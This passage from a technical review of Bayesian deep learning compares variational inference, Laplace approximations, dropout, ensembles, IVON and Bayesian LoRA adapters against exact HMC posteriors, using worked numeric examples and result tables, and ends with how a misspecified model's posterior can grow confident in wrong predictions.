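| 1, 0, 0 | −7.42 | 1.10 | −8.52 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (the prior) | −8.25 | 0 | −8.25 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | −7.65 | 0.46 | −8.11 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the exact posterior) | −7.81 | 0.20 | −8.01 |

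The exact posterior reaches the ELBO's upper limit, log p(D) = −8.01. Leaving out network C lowers the ELBO by only 0.105, although C contributed 83% of the predicted risk at the new input. The ELBO does not depend on a network's predictions at new inputs.

To maximise the ELBO, the software needs to know how it changes with μ and σ, but it cannot differentiate through a random draw. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, solved this for whole networks with a method they call Bayes by Backprop. Each training step goes as follows:

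1. Draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Set w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) so that σ stays positive whatever value ρ takes.
3. Compute F = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), an estimate of the negative ELBO from a single draw.
4. Find ∂F/∂w by backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network.
5. Lower μ in proportion to ∂F/∂w + ∂F/∂μ, and ρ in proportion to (∂F/∂w) × ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂F/∂ρ.

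Step 2 is the reparameterisation. All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on μ or σ, so w is a differentiable function of both. The product of ∂F/∂w and ε in the last step is used to adjust the width of each distribution. If the data loss rises whichever way the weight moves, this product is positive on average and σ shrinks. With small batches, the likelihood covers only part of the data, so the loss for each of M batches includes 1/M of the divergence from the prior.

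For predictions, the software averages over several draws from q. The method stores twice as many numbers as ordinary training.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Around its weights w*, it replaces the logarithm of the posterior with a quadratic curve, and the exponential of a downward quadratic is a Gaussian:

q(w) = N(w*, (H + λI)⁻¹)

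Here H is the curvature of the training loss at w*, I is the identity matrix and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. For a single weight with H + λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1. A flat loss gives a wide Gaussian because the data only weakly constrain that weight. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the result as a pragmatic estimate around one solution that does not faithfully represent all plausible weights.

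The exact curvature can be negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Software therefore usually replaces it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, JᵀΛJ, which never has negative curvature. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) defines J as the slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and Λ as the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

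The full version needs the 250-terabyte matrix, so practical versions keep only part of it. A diagonal version treats all weights as independent. A Kronecker-factored version ignores correlations between layers and approximates each layer's curvature by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this requires storing about a million numbers, compared with 5 × 10^11 for the layer's full covariance.

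A last-layer version keeps the full covariance, but only for the final layer's weights. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 weights, and their covariance takes up 53 megabytes. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) studies the more general case of a chosen subset of the weights.

*laplax* (2025), a software package for the Laplace approximation, lists two ways to get predictions from the Gaussian, one of which is to draw weight settings and run the network with each. However, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the approximation is known to underfit severely, meaning that its predictions don't match even the training data.

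The other is the linearised version, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around w*:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

The outputs then have a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x, w*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. If an output has a slope of 3 with respect to a weight whose standard deviation is 0.1, that weight alone gives the output a standard deviation of 0.3. The argument for this version is that the Gauss–Newton matrix already assumes the network is linear in its weights, so the predictions should make the same assumption.

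With the trained weights held fixed, λ sets only the width of the output distribution. Practitioners can tune it on held-out data, and *σTransfer* (2026) aims to find such settings on small networks and reuse them on large ones.

Linearising avoids repeated runs of the network but needs J(x) for every input. For the ResNet-18 with ten classes, J(x) has 112 million entries. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a million uncertain weights, it would have 10^11 entries and take up 400 gigabytes.

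Hauberg told students in an August 2026 lecture, *Bayesian deep learning*, that Laplace approximations had worked tolerably on small networks but badly on larger ones, and that using the Gauss–Newton matrix did not fix the poor samples. Hauberg called the results of treating only the last layer or a subnetwork "hit-or-miss".

### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally off during prediction. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the same input through the network several times and average the outputs. They showed that this is a form of variational inference in which q switches weights on and off at random. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a dropout rate of 10% and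 ten passes.

This method stores no extra numbers and doesn't change training. But the user chooses the dropout rate. At a rate of 10%, a weight of size 1 has a standard deviation of 0.3 whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million. More data can change the spread only by changing the weights.

A deep ensemble needs no new objective either. It consists of several networks, each trained in the ordinary way from different random weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. Five copies of the 11.2-million-weight network take up 224 megabytes, and require five times the training compute of one network and five passes per prediction.

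In an ensemble, training rather than the posterior determines how much weight each region gets, as it does with chains that start from trained networks and stay near them. Samplawski and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, because the members can settle in different modes, whereas a Gaussian around one network covers only one mode.

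In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a small 20-layer network. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 91.9 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
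| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer linearised Laplace | 91.5 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 91.9 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON models | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop, the most direct form of mean-field inference, was no better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. Last-layer Laplace hardly changed the log-likelihood. The ensemble beat every method that starts from a single network, except on calibration error.

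### Variational training of whole networks

Shen and colleagues developed the optimiser IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) to make mean-field inference work at larger scale. It gives every weight in the network its own independent Gaussian. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) explains that IVON's updates look almost the same as those of Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. Adam scales each weight's step by a running average of squared gradients, whereas IVON uses an estimate of the curvature and computes its gradients at a random draw from q.

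The estimate takes one multiplication per weight. If g is the gradient at the drawn weight w, then

h = g × (w − μ)/σ²

Where the curvature is constant, moving a weight changes its gradient by the curvature times the distance moved, so the average of h over many draws is the curvature. The weight's variance is then 1/(N(h + d)), where N is the number of training examples and d is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With 50,000 examples and h + d = 0.002, the standard deviation is 0.1.

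Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. The baseline was AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

| Uncertain weights (all of the network) | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Training hours, AdamW | Training hours, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
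| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | | |

The paper describes the computing requirements of the two optimisers as "nearly identical". This is true of its small image classifier, but the two language models with times recorded in the table took 23% and 19% longer.

Much of IVON's gain over SGD comes from better training rather than from averaging over networks. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with 25.6 million weights reached 76.6% accuracy with SGD. A single network at IVON's mean weights reached 77.3%, and an average over 64 draws reached 77.5%. Averaging mattered more for calibration error, which was 0.038 with SGD, 0.035 at the mean and 0.022 with 64 draws. For GPT-2, averaging lowered perplexity only with more than eight draws.

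IVON can also be fragile. In Shen and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 10%, the level of guessing, to 93% depending on the starting value for the curvature. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON training on a network of 83 weights broke down for 14 of 20 random seeds, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. IVON's best run fit the training data better than the rival method. The 83-weight runs did not use small batches, unlike the large-scale training for which Shen and colleagues designed IVON, so they are evidence about reliability more than about scale.

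A successor paper, *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025), adds a correction for batch noise to IVON halfway through training. It tests the correction on a model no larger than before, the 125-million-weight GPT-2, with about 50 billion tokens.

*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the ELBO with an objective based on the score, the gradient of a distribution's log density. Computing the posterior's score again doesn't require the evidence. In each round, the method draws weights from the current q and uses a batch of data to compute the posterior's score at those weights. It then adjusts q so that its score matches the posterior's, while keeping q close to the previous round's q.

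Kim uses a different objective because maximising the ELBO tends to make q fit one mode and miss the others. But in the large vision tests, q was a single Gaussian with independent weights, which could not have covered several separate modes under either objective.

The largest network in those tests was a vision transformer with 305 million weights, all treated as uncertain. Kim centred the prior on publicly available pretrained weights rather than training the network from scratch. On four sets of photographs, the error rate fell from 8.1% to 7.7% for pets, 12.5% to 12.0% for flowers, 54.3% to 52.3% for aircraft and 34.1% to 32.5% for textures. Each training step took 0.43 seconds instead of 0.20 and used 10% more memory. Kim compared calibration only with other Bayesian methods, so it is unclear how much calibration improved over ordinary training.

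### Bayesian adapters in large language models

Methods for models with billions of weights usually make only a small added part uncertain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a pretrained model, that is, to train it further on a specific task. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The Bayesian versions all keep W₀ fixed but differ in what else they treat as certain. Samplawski and colleagues describe three of these versions, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applies IVON to adapters. *BaLoRA* (2026) and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) are more recent.

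| Method | What is uncertain | Form of q | Uncertain numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | Kronecker-factored Gaussian around a trained adapter | 65,536 |
| IVON-LoRA | A and B | Independent Gaussians | 65,536 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B | Driven by inducing matrices with a flexible, non-Gaussian distribution | 65,536 |
| BLoB | A only | Independent Gaussians | 32,768 |
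| BaLoRA | A only | Gaussian noise that depends on the input | 32,768 |
| ScalaBL | A scaling vector between B and A | Independent Gaussians | 8 |

Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA (AdamW) | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
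| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten draws | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate, and its sampling and update steps added only 1.5 milliseconds to a training step of 167 milliseconds. BLoB and the factored Laplace approximation gave better probabilities. In the two Laplace rows, accuracy fell by almost three points and the improvement in calibration disappeared when the weights within each layer were assumed to be independent.

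Cong and colleagues obtained the IVON figures with a pruning step that is hard to justify on Bayesian grounds. After training, they set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance, which noticeably improved calibration. But a large variance means that the data leave a weight undetermined, and pruning treats that weight as if it were known to be zero.

Samplawski and colleagues tested adapters on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. On a standard question set, the Bayesian methods did no better overall than temperature scaling, which fits a single number on held-out data to make all predictions more or less confident. Their advantage with small training sets vanished as the sets grew. Most of the Bayesian methods needed ten passes per prediction, and the Laplace version needed far more memory than the others as models grew.

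The Bayesian methods did better in a test that used the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. All of them except Laplace gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning, and ScalaBL did especially well.

### Does treating part of a network count as scaling?

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) gives the main theoretical argument for treating only some weights as random. It proves that networks with only a few random weights can approximate any sufficiently smooth distribution of outcomes given the input. If an early layer has one random bias, a large enough set of fixed weights after it can turn the bias's distribution into an outcome distribution with two peaks, a long tail or any other continuous shape, and the shape can differ for each input. The bias's own distribution does not need to be trained.

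The result requires enough fixed units to carry the input through each layer. According to the paper, it probably also requires some randomness before the final layer. Last-layer methods don't have this, because they treat only the final weights as random. If those weights are Gaussian, the output before conversion to probabilities is Gaussian at every input, whatever the earlier layers do.

But being able to represent a distribution is different from inferring it. A partly random network could in principle reproduce the posterior predictive of a fully Bayesian one, but nothing in its training makes it do so at inputs far from the data. In practice, the method sets the fixed weights to one trained value and treats that value as known.

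Suppose two versions of the early layers fit the data equally well and have equal posterior probability. At a new input, the first predicts a 0.02 chance of harm and the second predicts 0.40, and uncertainty in the last layer gives each prediction a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within each version is 0.0001, while the variance between them is 0.0361. A last-layer method that starts from the first version will give 0.02 ± 0.01 and miss 99.7% of the epistemic variance.

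Evidence is mixed on whether treating only a few parameters as uncertain is enough. ScalaBL's success with eight uncertain numbers per matrix suggests that a few well-chosen ones can be enough to guide the choice of training data. But on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace barely improved log-likelihood over ordinary training, while an ensemble of whole networks improved it a lot. Some methods fall between these two. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025), for example, trains several last layers on one shared network and pushes their predictions apart. This makes prediction fast, but all the last layers still depend on the same features.

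The size of the base model is therefore a poor measure of how far Bayesian inference has scaled. A language model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices per layer, each the same size as in the example, has 4.2 million adapter weights. That is fewer weights than the ResNet-18 has, and less than 1% of the number that IVON treated as uncertain in the largest GPT-2.

Samplawski and colleagues write that adapters still capture uncertainty in the full weight space. Draws from an adapter posterior do change the full matrix, but with B fixed, as in BLoB, they can shift a layer's 4,096 outputs along only eight directions. The posterior describes uncertainty about what the model learned from the fine-tuning data. All the draws share the same pretrained weights, so they can all repeat an error from pretraining, and comparing them would not reveal it.

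## How closely the approximations match the exact posterior

The comparisons of approximate methods so far have mostly used accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on test data. None of them measures how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one, although researchers often treat a high test likelihood as evidence that the two are close.

### Why a poor approximation can score well

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, examined this assumption on problems small enough for a long HMC run to stand in for the exact posterior. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on points from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle of the input range, and scored its predictions over the whole range. One method, probabilistic backpropagation, gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Its mean prediction matched HMC's,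 but it was far more certain. Even so, its average log-likelihood on the test points was higher, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC.

The approximation scored well because its mean prediction happened to match the curve in the gap. Suppose that at some input in a gap, the exact posterior predictive and an approximation have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. If the outcomes scatter around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average log-likelihood is −1.04 for the exact posterior and −0.73 for the approximation. If the curve bends inside the gap and the outcomes centre 2 units away with the same scatter, the averages are −3.04 and −8.73. The exact posterior is wide because the training data are consistent with both cases.

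Yao and colleagues also built a data set whose curve varied about as much as the prior allowed, with only two training points in the middle region. There, HMC scored −1.40 and probabilistic backpropagation scored −107.

An approximation can also score well on test likelihood by being too wide. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grew with the input, using a model that assumed constant noise and had an exact posterior that was easy to calculate. They started from a Gaussian very close to that posterior and widened it in steps. Each step moved it further from the exact posterior but raised the test likelihood, because the extra width made up for the noise missing from the model. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. The version with the best test score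 put it between −0.29 and 1.99, so a researcher who chose by test score could no longer have concluded that the slope was positive. The paper also found cases with little or no misspecification in which the less accurate approximation had the higher test likelihood.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Some approximations cannot match the exact posterior however well one fits them. In 2020, Foong, Burt and colleagues, in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their first theorem assumes that every weight has an independent Gaussian distribution. Take two inputs, p and q, on a straight line through the origin and on opposite sides of it, and a third input r between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then the variance of the network's output f satisfies

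Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same bound holds if the line crosses one of the coordinate planes at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. The theorem does not cover other lines, but lines between random points behaved similarly in numerical tests.

The second theorem covers dropout in the same kind of network, provided that the inputs themselves are not dropped. The output variance is then a convex function of the input, so at any point on the straight line between two inputs, it is never greater than the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

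Suppose the points p and q are in two different clusters of training data, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each point. Halfway between them, the standard deviation can be at most 0.14 with independent Gaussians and at most 0.1 with dropout, even if the clusters are far apart with no data in between.

The proof starts from the formula for the output:

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢ × max(0, aᵢ(x))

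Here aᵢ(x) is the total input to hidden unit i, which is a linear function of x, wᵢ is the unit's output weight and b is a constant. If the first layer is fixed and the output weights are independent, their variances add up:

Var f(x) = Var(b) + Σ Var(wᵢ) × max(0, aᵢ(x))²

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and grows quadratically on the other, so each term is convex, and so is the sum. This proves the result for dropout, which leaves the first layer fixed. With independent Gaussians, the first layer is also random and adds a second variance term. That term is not convex, but Foong and colleagues showed that it is restricted enough to give the weaker bound with a sum on the right-hand side.

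The restriction disappears when the weights can be dependent. If two output weights are negatively correlated, their errors can cancel at the clusters and leave a large variance between the clusters. Because the restriction comes from independence, the theorems hold for any prior, optimiser or training objective, and they cover every method that draws weights from independent Gaussians, including the diagonal Laplace approximation.

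The bound does harm only if the exact posterior is uncertain between clusters. Foong and colleagues tested this on a problem with two clusters, using HMC and a Gaussian process as references. As its hidden layers become infinitely wide, a Bayesian network turns into a Gaussian process, whose predictions can be calculated exactly. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as near the data.

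### Whether depth removes the restriction

Adding a second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough two-hidden-layer network of this kind, with independent Gaussian weights or with dropout, can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance functions over a bounded region of inputs.

Their construction for Gaussian weights uses only two units in the second hidden layer. Nearly fixed weights make the first unit compute g(x), up to a constant, and the second compute the square root of h(x). The output is then

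f(x) ≈ g(x) + w × √h(x)

where w is a single random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. Since h can have any shape, it can be small at two clusters and large between them.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, go further, arguing that independence between weights does little harm in deep networks. Multiplying layers together creates dependence even if the weights are independent. For example, if two paths through a network have strengths w × u and w × v, a high value of w strengthens both. If w has a variance of 0.04 and u and v both average 1, the covariance between the two strengths is 0.04. In a network without activation functions, three layers of independent weights are enough to correlate every pair of entries in the product matrix. The Kronecker-factored Gaussian, which people use because it includes correlations, is a special case of such a product.

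Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, with two hidden layers and enough units, independent weights can reproduce the whole posterior predictive density at each input, subject to some smoothness conditions. Foong's theorem covers only the mean and variance of that density. Neither result shows that training will find the right distribution, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Both constructions require very small variances for most weights, and the ELBO penalises these. With a standard Gaussian prior, shrinking a weight's standard deviation to 0.01 lowers the ELBO by about 4.1. For 10,000 weights the total reduction is about 41,000, and a better fit to a few hundred training examples could hardly make up for that.

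Foong and colleagues compared the approximations that training finds with the exact Gaussian process, using networks with one to ten hidden layers. They divided the exact standard deviation by the approximate one at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. Between the clusters, the ratio was often around 10 for both mean-field inference and dropout, which means the approximate standard deviation was about ten times too small. At the clusters, it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help. The researchers then started training from a distribution that already had the right variance between the clusters, and maximising the ELBO removed that variance. The objective is therefore at least partly responsible, because a good starting point would have been enough if the optimiser had merely failed to find a good solution.

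Farquhar and colleagues' own evidence comes from HMC samples for networks of about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with all correlations between weights and one with none, and measured how far each was from the samples. The two distances differed greatly for shallow networks but were nearly equal for deeper ones. However, they deliberately sampled only one mode of the posterior, and their samples were less reliable for the deeper networks. They also measured distance between distributions over weights, while Foong and colleagues measured the variance of the predictions.

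Their other evidence is that methods with and without correlations between weights perform similarly on ImageNet. This similarity is weak evidence that the methods are close to the posterior, and it is only partial. One of the methods, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a training run passes through. Including correlations left its accuracy about the same but roughly halved its calibration error, from 0.046 to 0.020 on one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 on another.

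The disagreement matters in practice when a system uses its uncertainty to choose what to learn next. Foong and colleagues gave each method five examples from a data set about ship engines, then added 50 more, each time selecting the input with the highest predicted variance. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process's prediction error was 0.04 with examples chosen this way and 0.12 with random ones. For mean-field inference, choosing examples raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as predicting zero every time, because the method never selected examples from the clusters nearest the middle. With four hidden layers, choosing examples barely changed mean-field inference's error, which was 0.31 with chosen examples and 0.32 with random ones, but still reduced the Gaussian process's error from 0.16 to 0.05.

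### Distances from the HMC samples

For larger networks, the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues drew for CIFAR-10 serve as the reference. Gillis and Trappenberg still called such samples the gold standard in 2026.

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC consider the same class most likely. Total variation distance measures how far apart their class probabilities are, averaged over the test images. They computed both measures for ordinary test images and for artificially corrupted ones.

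| Method | Agreement, ordinary (%) | Total variation, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0 | 0.074 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 92.7 | 0.099 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| The same with rescaled steps | 91.0 | 0.111 | 79.7 | 0.205 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 92.0 | 0.109 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
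| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Single network (SGD) | 85.5 | 0.190 | 72.0 | 0.334 |

The first row shows how much the HMC chains differ from one another, so about 0.074 is the smallest distance one could expect from another method on ordinary images. The best sampler exceeds this by 0.025, the ensemble by 0.041 and mean-field inference by 0.062. On corrupted images, the HMC chains disagree about the most likely class 14% of the time, which makes the reference less certain.

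In the paper's table, the ensemble was slightly worse than both Langevin dynamics and plain stochastic-gradient HMC in total variation on ordinary images, although the text states that it beat them. It beat both in agreement on corrupted images. It is safer to conclude that the ensemble was about as close to HMC as the simpler samplers and clearly closer than mean-field inference.

Ensembles aren't trained to approximate the posterior, yet they came closer to it than a method designed to do so, probably because their members can settle in different modes. In a two-dimensional slice through the weight space, samples from a single HMC chain fell into three apparently separate peaks, while the 50 draws from the mean-field Gaussian were all variations on one trained network.

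Suppose the posterior has four equally probable regions, which give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 of showing a cat, with little variation inside each region. The exact predictive probability is 0.55. An ensemble with members in all four regions predicts this value even though it ignores the variation inside them. A Gaussian around the first region predicts 0.9, even if it describes that region accurately. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the ensemble also used 50 full training runs.

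Both distances are averages over the test set, so they can be small even when the errors at some inputs are large. An average total variation of 0.115 could mean a distance of 0.115 on every image, or a distance of 1, the maximum, on 11.5% of the images and 0 on the rest.

### When the exact predictive has several peaks

Whether a single-peaked approximation is good enough for prediction depends on the shape of the exact posterior predictive. The discrete inner-layer weights that let Fisher and Marzouk calculate it were usually 200,000 candidate settings drawn at random from a Gaussian, and the final-layer weights had a Gaussian prior. With the inner layers fixed, the network is an ordinary linear regression on its last hidden layer, which has an exact Gaussian solution. The posterior predictive is the weighted sum of these solutions:

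p(y | x, D) = Σⱼ P(θⱼ | D) × N(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²(x))

Here θⱼ is the j-th candidate for the inner weights, and mⱼ(x) and sⱼ²(x) are the mean and variance of its prediction. The candidate's weight, P(θⱼ | D), is proportional to how well it fits the training data after averaging over the final layer.

The sum has several peaks at an input only if several candidates have substantial weight and their predictions are far enough apart. Two equally weighted Gaussians with the same width merge into one peak unless their means differ by more than two standard deviations. The observation noise in these tests had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the predictions of two equally weighted candidates would have to differ by more than 0.2 to form separate peaks.

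The number of candidates that kept weight depended on the number of training examples, n, and the number of final-layer weights, p. If p was much larger than n, many candidates could fit the data almost perfectly. If n was much larger than p, no candidate fitted perfectly, but many fitted about equally well. In both cases, the predictive distribution often had several peaks. With 100 or 1,000 input dimensions and n close to p, often only one candidate kept much weight and the predictive distribution had a single peak.

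This last result seems to come from the random choice of candidates. When Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates that should all fit the data about as well as possible, the predictive usually had several peaks even with n equal to p. Its variance also did not shrink when the network, the number of inputs and the training set grew in proportion. Under that scaling, more data would not bring a single-peaked approximation closer to the exact predictive.

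With a continuous prior, the exact predictive might have one broad peak instead of several, because predictions from settings between the listed candidates could fill the gaps between the peaks. An approximation built around one candidate would still be too narrow, so it would understate uncertainty with or without the gaps.

### Too much variance near the data, too little elsewhere

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field inference, which textbooks usually describe as overconfident, can also make underconfident predictions, even when the model is correct. The paper analyses Bayesian linear regression, where both the exact posterior and the best mean-field Gaussian have formulas. The two have the same mean. The mean-field variance of a weight is the variance it would have under the exact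 posterior if all the other weights were known.

A case with two weights shows the consequence. Suppose that the two inputs were always equal in the training data, so that the data determine the sum of the weights but reveal nothing about their difference. Let each weight have a prior variance of 1, and let the data reduce the variance of a prediction at a typical input from 1 to 0.0099. For inputs of length 1, the variances are:

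| Quantity | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.505 | 0.0196 |
| Prediction where the inputs are equal, as in training | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| Prediction where the inputs are opposite | 1.0 | 0.0196 |

Mean-field inference understates the variance of each weight by a factor of 26. It also understates the variance of predictions at unfamiliar inputs by a factor of 51, but overstates it by a factor of 2 at inputs like the training data. The exact posterior is long in one direction and thin in the other. Mean-field inference fits a Gaussian with independent weights, which cannot tilt to match that shape, so the fit is too short in the long direction and too wide in the thin one. The data determine the thin direction, and predictions at familiar inputs depend only on that direction, so their variance comes out too high.

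Odgers and colleagues compared the mean-field and exact predictive variances for any linear regression whose weights all have the same prior variance. They proved that the mean-field variance is never smaller than the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, but never larger when averaged over inputs from all directions equally.

The excess grows with the number of weights. With 1,024 equal inputs instead of two and the same amount of information in the data, the exact variance at a familiar input of length 1 is still 0.0099, but the mean-field variance is 0.91, so the data have barely reduced the approximation's uncertainty there. Shrinking the mean-field variance brings the approximation closer to the exact predictions on familiar inputs, which may be one reason why artificially sharpened "cold" posteriors help mean-field methods. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice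 and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a pronounced effect of this kind for mean-field methods on image classifiers, but results for other approximations varied.

Evidence for actual neural networks is thinner. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks with IVON on the same simple curve, and the one with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. They did not compute the exact posterior for either network. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved a more extreme result for networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh. As these networks get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior. Sheinkman and Wade saw this happen in sigmoid networks with 1,000 and 2,000 hidden units, but not with ReLU units. HMC gave intervals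 that were too narrow in the same tests, and they suggest that its chains may have explored too little. A mean-field approximation can therefore look too wide because the HMC run used as the reference was too short.

The linear result also fits the measurements of Foong and colleagues, who found too much uncertainty at the clusters and far too little between them. It fits less well with CIFAR-10, where Izmailov and colleagues found that mean-field predictions were more confident than HMC's on ordinary test images, which resemble the training data. One possible explanation is that the posterior in linear regression has a single peak, so the only error comes from treating the weights as independent. In a deep network, a Gaussian around one solution also leaves out the disagreement between that solution and others, which makes it too confident. Treating the weights as independent has the opposite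 effect on inputs like the training data, so the missing solutions may have mattered more on CIFAR-10.

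## Whether the exact posterior matches the data

So far, the exact posterior has been the standard for judging approximations. But even if software could compute it perfectly, the predictions could still be wrong. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the weight settings the model contains, and how much each setting gets depends on assumptions about the data that may be false.

### A posterior that becomes certain of the wrong answer

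Suppose an outcome always falls very close to −1 or +1, each half of the time. The model assumes outcomes follow a single Gaussian with unknown mean m and standard deviation 0.1. The prior for m is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After n observations, split evenly between the two clusters, the posterior for m is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + 100n). The posterior predictive has the same mean, and its variance is larger by the noise variance of 0.01.

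| Observations | Standard deviation of m | Standard deviation of the prediction | Log density at the actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.005 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.122 | −32.2 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | −48.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | −48.6 |

The model predicts best before it has any data, when its uncertainty about m spreads the prediction widely enough to cover both clusters. After 100 observations, about 95% of its predictive probability lies between −0.2 and 0.2, where no data occur, and its epistemic uncertainty is almost zero.

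The posterior also understates the uncertainty about m. If 55 of the 100 observations fall near +1, the posterior centres on 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Another 100 observations with the opposite split would give −0.10 with the same standard deviation. The centre typically varies by about 0.1 from one data set to the next, ten times the posterior standard deviation.

An equal mixture of the predictions from m = −1 and m = +1 would be nearly perfect. Bayes' rule can't produce this mixture because it scores each value of m by how well that value alone explains all the data. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) makes the same point more generally, saying that Bayesian averaging assumes one weight setting is correct, so predictions can get worse as data accumulate if the truth is a combination of settings.

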